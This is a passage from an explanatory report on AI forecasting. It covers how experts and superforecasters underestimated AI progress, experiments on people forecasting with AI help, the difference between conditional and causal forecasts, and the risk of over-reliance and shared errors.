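The same thing happened in the eighth survey, in April and May 2026. It asked about a measure from METR, an independent evaluator, that rates the difficulty of software tasks by how long they would take a human expert. At the start of the survey, the best model could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

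Superforecasters have since become less cautious. In the eighth survey, they expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. Assuming AGI arrives this century, their median date for it was 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts. Since the previous summer, they had also raised their forecast of AI's effect on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts had. The AGI question asked when most panelists would agree that AGI exists, and forecasts of the panel's own future opinions are easy to misread. FRI corrected its launch report and the accompanying post, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers found an error in how it had presented a question of this kind.

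In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, LEAP panelist Benjamin Todd (2026) compares a wider set of forecasts with results, including forecasts he got wrong himself. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists' forecasts. AI had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, that experts did somewhat better, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

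Other forecasts overestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 88% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, where the best result was 81%. Progress was also slower than in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put actual progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and Todd cites a later estimate of 70–90%. Most forecasters were right, though, that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

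Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He compares task lengths projected from METR's measure with data on AI's work inside two companies, and finds the projections 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. If he is right, forecasters who underestimated benchmark scores may have been closer to the truth about practical ability. The revenue figures are harder to explain this way, because customers were paying for practical use.

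The biggest misses were in mathematics. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. According to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. Todd writes that in September AI seems to have solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

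Alexander thinks forecasting usually succeeds but that AI is an exception, though he reports that some experts see no systematic failure. One surprise isn't enough to show a systematic failure, because events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. The many forecasting errors are also not independent. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and that he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. If many forecasters misjudged whether it would last, they would have been wrong about dozens of benchmarks at once. But the XPT forecasts from 2022 were also too low, so the error began before the recent acceleration.

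The XPT result in favour of trend extrapolation is of limited help here, because forecasters have to choose which trend to extrapolate. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gives an example in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In January 2026, the longest software tasks that AI could complete half the time took people about five hours. Extrapolating the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra raised her forecast to 24 hours in case progress had sped up. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and she already thought her forecast was much too low, though the estimate for that model was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

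There is little evidence that AI systems predict AI progress better than people do. In Alexander's example, the systems made the same mistake as people, probably because they rely on much of the same information, including human forecasts and market prices. A high ForecastBench score is therefore not a good reason to prefer an AI system's forecast about AI to an expert's. FRI could test this by giving the leading systems each new LEAP survey on the day it opens and later scoring them against the panelists and a few simple trend lines.

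## AI forecasts in decisions and the danger of over-reliance

AI forecasts are cheap and fast enough to use on questions that nobody would pay people to answer. Alexander estimates that a superforecaster team costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, and prediction markets cover only questions that attract traders. De Neufville says an AI system can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. The system built by Preseen, the company he works with, read official results in Amharic for a question about an Ethiopian election. A ministry weighing five versions of a policy could get forecasts for all five, and new ones whenever circumstances changed.

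Few published accounts describe governments using AI forecasts in decisions. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* describes a use in grantmaking, where the company's software estimates what no funding, partial funding or full funding would do for an applicant's goal. The company sells these forecasts and does not report whether funders who used them chose better grants.

### People forecasting with AI help

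*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on whether an AI assistant makes ordinary people better forecasters. In November 2023, 991 people answered six numerical questions, such as how many migrants would reach Europe by sea that December. Two groups could consult GPT-4-Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model. The researchers told one group's assistant to follow the principles of superforecasting, and the other's to be overconfident and neglect base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before. A control group had an older, weaker model that was told not to forecast.

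Average error was 24% lower with the good assistant than in the control group, and 28% lower with the biased one, even though the biased assistant's own forecasts were worse on all six questions. When the researchers asked for its forecast directly, the biased assistant overestimated the number of migrants by 471%, compared with 20% for the good assistant.

Much of the puzzle comes from one question, which asked for Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the network's computing power. Many participants may have confused the hash rate with Bitcoin's price, a far smaller number. People with the biased assistant gave much higher answers, which were closer to the truth. Without that question, the good assistant reduced error by 41% and the biased one by 29%, though the researchers decided to exclude the question only after seeing the data. Because the control group also had an AI model, the experiment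 does not show how people with an assistant compare with people working alone.

GPT-4-Turbo was a much weaker forecaster than today's systems, so the practical question has changed. Officials now need to know whether a person improves on the AI forecast or spoils it. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, ran a pilot with 78 people in Berkeley, who worked in teams of three on questions from Polymarket. Ming sorted those with AI access by how they had used it:

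| Forecaster | People | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

The people who used the AI to check their own guesses did worse than if they had answered 50% every time. Even those who mostly adopted the AI's answer were less accurate than the models alone, the weakest of which scored 0.071. But the groups were tiny, teammates influenced one another, and Ming sorted people into groups afterward, so the pilot cannot show that how they used the AI caused the differences.

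Few experiments measure how far people move their own estimates towards AI forecasts. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants made a forecast, saw advice and then revised their forecast. They moved about 65% of the way towards advice from a company's AI system, and 55% of the way towards advice from either a personal AI assistant or a human expert. When they saw both AI recommendations at once, they gave their own first forecast only 35% of the weight. These figures show heavy reliance, but not whether it was excessive, since moving most of the way towards good advice is sensible.

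Explanations can make people rely more heavily on an AI forecast. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) describes an experiment in which people predicted sale prices with the help of an AI's estimate. Those who saw a standard breakdown of how each input had affected the estimate tended to stay closer to it. An official who asks for the reasons behind a forecast may therefore become less likely to question it.

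### From a probability to the effect of a policy

A probability alone gives a decision maker little to act on. De Neufville argues that decision makers also need to know why an outcome is likely, what would make it more or less likely, and how the alternatives compare. More accurate forecasts don't guarantee a better result either. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites a bakery trial in which AI support improved sales forecasts and reduced waste, but total sales fell.

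Forecasts that compare alternatives are easy to misread. In an example from FutureSearch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 estimated a 62% chance that AI would cause more than $1 billion in damage if the US passed a law pausing the training of frontier AI before the end of 2026, and an 8% chance if it did not. A reader could wrongly conclude that a pause would make such damage nearly eight times as likely.

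The model's reasoning pointed elsewhere. It gave the law a 1.5% chance and expected it to pass only after some shock had alarmed politicians, and such a shock would also make large damages likely. Three different questions are easy to confuse here:

- An ordinary forecast gives the chance of disaster whatever Congress does. From the model's figures, this is 0.015 × 0.62 + 0.985 × 0.08, or about 8.8%.
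- A conditional forecast gives the chance of disaster in those futures in which Congress passes the law.
- A causal forecast gives the difference that passing the law would make.

Some invented numbers show how far apart the answers can be. Suppose that a pause always halves the risk, from 80% to 40% after a shock and from 10% to 5% otherwise. Out of 1,000 possible futures:

| | Futures | Futures with a disaster |
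|---|---|---|
| Shock, pause | 50 | 20 |
| Shock, no pause | 50 | 40 |
| No shock, pause | 20 | 1 |
| No shock, no pause | 880 | 88 |

A disaster occurs in 21 of the 70 futures with a pause (30%) and in 128 of the 930 without one (14%). A perfectly accurate conditional forecast would make the pause look harmful, because most pauses follow a shock. To find the causal effect, an analyst must compare futures that are alike apart from the pause. If Congress paused training in all 1,000 futures, there would be 85 disasters, compared with 170 if it never did.

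Researchers at FRI told Alexander that a forecaster can approximate a causal answer by combining many conditional forecasts, each specifying more of the background. Ten yes-or-no background facts produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people but manageable for software. Someone still has to list the important common causes, and the list must leave out anything the policy itself would change, or the comparison will omit part of the policy's effect.

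FutureSearch's simpler approach is to tell its system to imagine advising someone who is about to make a decision. The company says this works only when a specific person is deciding, supplies the context, will act soon and cannot easily reverse the choice. Grants usually meet these conditions but an act of Congress does not, and the company says it has not fixed its pause example. It judges the method by reading the system's reasoning and reports no comparison with what grants later achieved.

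### Tests of conditional and causal forecasts

The first sign that models might struggle with such questions came from ForecastBench's original combination questions, on which the best model fell further behind superforecasters. Combination questions require a forecaster to judge how events are linked. Karger and colleagues give the example of a record high for the S&P 500 share index and a US recession. A good forecast of each event is not enough to tell how likely both are to happen.

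Small mistakes about the link between two events matter most when the condition is unlikely. A conditional probability is the chance of both events divided by the chance of the condition. In the pause example, 62% implies a 0.93% chance that both the law and the disaster happen. Lowering or raising that 0.93% by half a percentage point would change the conditional forecast to 29% or 95%.

FRI tested models on conditional questions around late 2025. They did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, apparently because they partly misunderstood the task. The only public account, Alexander's, gives no scores. The researchers he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. FRI is preparing a new test, but several companies already sell conditional forecasts.

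Forecasts of a decision's effects are harder to check because we only see the outcome of the choice that was made. To test such forecasts, FRI used Freeciv, a free strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations compete. For *ForecastBench-Sim*, researchers saved games at turn 60, either switched a civilisation's government to a republic or gave it 500 gold, and let the game continue. Models forecast the later state of the game with and without being told of the change, and the researchers scored both forecasts against what happened in the changed game.

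All nine models in the main comparison scored better by 0.013 to 0.062 on average when they knew about the change. So they adjusted in roughly the right direction, but their forecasts could still be poor. In a separate check, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.169 on the ordinary questions and 0.360 on questions about the switch to a republic, which is worse than always answering 50%. FRI calls these runs demonstrations. The game also has fixed rules and simple computer opponents, whereas people affected by a real policy adapt to it.

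Evidence from real interventions is more encouraging. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) compares AI forecasts with the results of economics research on 1,459 questions from 36 papers. The forecasts were much more accurate than predicting either no effect or the average effect in other papers. The models' uncertainty ranges also contained the true result about as often as they should. A ministry planning a training scheme or cash payment that resembles past experiments could reasonably use such a forecast as a starting point. The study is weaker evidence that AI can forecast the effects of a national law without close precedents.

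### Choosing and wording the question

ForecastBench supplies the questions, so it does not test whether a system can work out what a decision maker should ask. Good Judgment collects topics from decision makers and warns that forecasting could otherwise become "a parlor game". In the pause example, the question covers damage above $1 billion but not the harm from delaying useful technology. Someone would also have to decide whether AI was the main cause of an event, which the companies involved would probably dispute.

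Adler (2025), who writes forecasting questions professionally, tested leading models on this task in *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can't Ask the Right Questions* and found them inadequate. AI may now be able to do much of the routine work. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, used AI research agents to write 1,499 questions and to determine the answers months later. But finding questions whose answers would change a decision is a different skill. For *Conditional Trees*, by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), experts on AI risk built networks of linked questions to find the most informative ones, though FRI has found that highly informative questions are rare.

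### Long and unfamiliar questions

Users who trust AI forecasts on short-range questions with plenty of data may extend that trust to long-range or unfamiliar ones, but there is good evidence that accuracy does not always carry over. *Is Capability a Liability?* tested models on quantities that grow ever faster and then may suddenly stop growing, such as cases in an epidemic. For US measles outbreaks between 1928 and 1962, more capable models tended to make better forecasts two weeks ahead, with a rank correlation of 0.64 between capability and accuracy. At 20 weeks they tended to make worse ones, with a correlation of −0.41. The more capable models extrapolated the growth too far, which raised the top of their predicted range well above what happened.

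Having the relevant facts did not always stop models from extending a trend too far. In a test on Brazilian hyperinflation, Claude Opus 4.6's response mentioned that a currency reform could end the price rises, but its median forecast followed the trend and was about seven million times too high. Yes-or-no scoring can miss such errors because a forecast slightly above the threshold may get the same score as one a million times above it. The experiments mostly gave models bare numbers and limited their reasoning. Adding the country and start date reversed the pattern for COVID-19, but identifying the data made no difference for hyperinflation.

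De Neufville now believes that people often use judgment as a shortcut because the full analysis would take too long, and that AI can base almost every part of a forecast on explicit base rates. Where precedents exist, this is a persuasive reply to those who think AI lacks judgment. A record of how past epidemics ended, for example, would have helped in forecasting measles. For an unprecedented event, someone still has to choose which past cases count as similar. That choice can go badly, as in forecasts of AI progress, where people and AI systems have both been too cautious.

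A published track record helps protect against over-reliance if it covers the same kind of question and the same time span as the forecast being used. Metaculus's results, for example, don't show how reliable a ten-year forecast is.

### Repeated prices and shared errors

An AI forecast that follows the market price adds no independent information, and an official who sees both may mistake their agreement for confirmation. Some models copied market prices on ForecastBench. The Financial Times found something similar when it tested an AI system on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. According to Good Judgment, the system did about as well as the market, and it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers" for the April 2026 meeting.

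Good Judgment's *Alternative data* cites an earlier Financial Times analysis that found superforecasters 30% more accurate than futures prices at predicting the Fed's rate decisions in 2024–2025. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was at first below 90%. The Fed did cut rates, but a forecast of 100% beat one of 92% by only 0.006 in Brier score. The Fed has only eight scheduled meetings a year, so the comparison covers few decisions.

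Decision-makers can guard against over-reliance by comparing every forecast with the market price and asking the supplier for a version made without it. Most policy choices have no market, however. For those, a track record that depends on market prices is a poor guide to accuracy, because ordinary models scored close to chance on ForecastBench's market questions when FRI withheld the prices.

Errors can also spread if many institutions rely on similar models. Averaging forecasts helps because separate mistakes partly cancel. If n forecasters have equally large errors with variance σ², and the correlation between any two is ρ, then:

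Variance of the average error = σ² × (1/n + (1 − 1/n) × ρ)

Averaging ten forecasts with unrelated errors reduces the error variance to a tenth of a single forecast's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls only to 82%, so ten agencies that consult similar systems have little more protection against error than one.

Evidence that this happens in practice is mixed. When Schoenegger and colleagues left out the Bitcoin question, individuals with the biased assistant were more accurate than the control group, but their median forecasts were worse, with an error of 0.28 compared with 0.15. With the Bitcoin question included, their median forecasts were better than the control group's. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots in Metaculus's summer tournament scored −12.08 against the professionals, while the best ten nearly matched the professionals. Shared errors could explain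 the full team's low score, but so could a large number of weak bots. Nobody has directly measured the danger to institutions, so it remains an inference from these results.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can become wrong because people act on it. Suppose a government will act against an outbreak only if the forecast risk is above 50%, and that action reduces the risk from 80% to 20%. A forecast of 80% prompts action, which lowers the risk to 20%, while a forecast of 20% prevents action and leaves the risk at 80%. No single number is right, but a forecaster can accurately say that the risk is 80% without action and 20% with it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) develops this solution formally and notes that a conditional forecast can itself affect which condition occurs.

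Human forecasts have had this effect. Karger and colleagues note that predictions about COVID-19 in early 2020 prompted local lockdowns. The effect also gives power to whoever supplies the forecasts. Harford quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, author of *Prophecy*, who argues that the only way to be certain where people will be tomorrow is to make them go there. She worries that powerful companies could use predictions to shape events. So far this argument is about incentives and offers no evidence that any supplier has slanted a forecast. But the pause example has a clear conflict of interest, because the law would restrict the company whose model gave the forecast.

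### Human review and what people learn

Suppliers and critics of AI forecasts often recommend human review, and Good Judgment always keeps people involved in its client work. Review helps only if the reviewers improve the forecasts, which many of Ming's participants failed to do. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* cites a large retail experiment in which automated forecasts did best when uncertainty was high and the horizon was short. People improved accuracy in stable conditions over longer periods. An agency could learn where its staff improve forecasts by recording their predictions before they see the AI's, then scoring the original AI forecast and the revised one separately.

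People who rely on AI forecasts, even accurate ones, may lose the benefits of forecasting for themselves. Harford argues that much of the value of forecasting comes from bringing experts and decision makers together to think through what might happen. He cites research by Mellers, Tetlock and Arkes, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments reduces political polarisation, presumably because good forecasting requires an open mind. No one has tested whether officials lose these benefits when they delegate forecasting to AI.

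Software could leave more of the thinking to its users. Ming gave another 30 people a model that responded with questions instead of answers. Thirty percent of them reasoned back and forth with it, compared with 21% of those who had ordinary models. The people who would otherwise have copied an answer did no better than people without AI, and users rated the experience about 1 or 2 out of 10.
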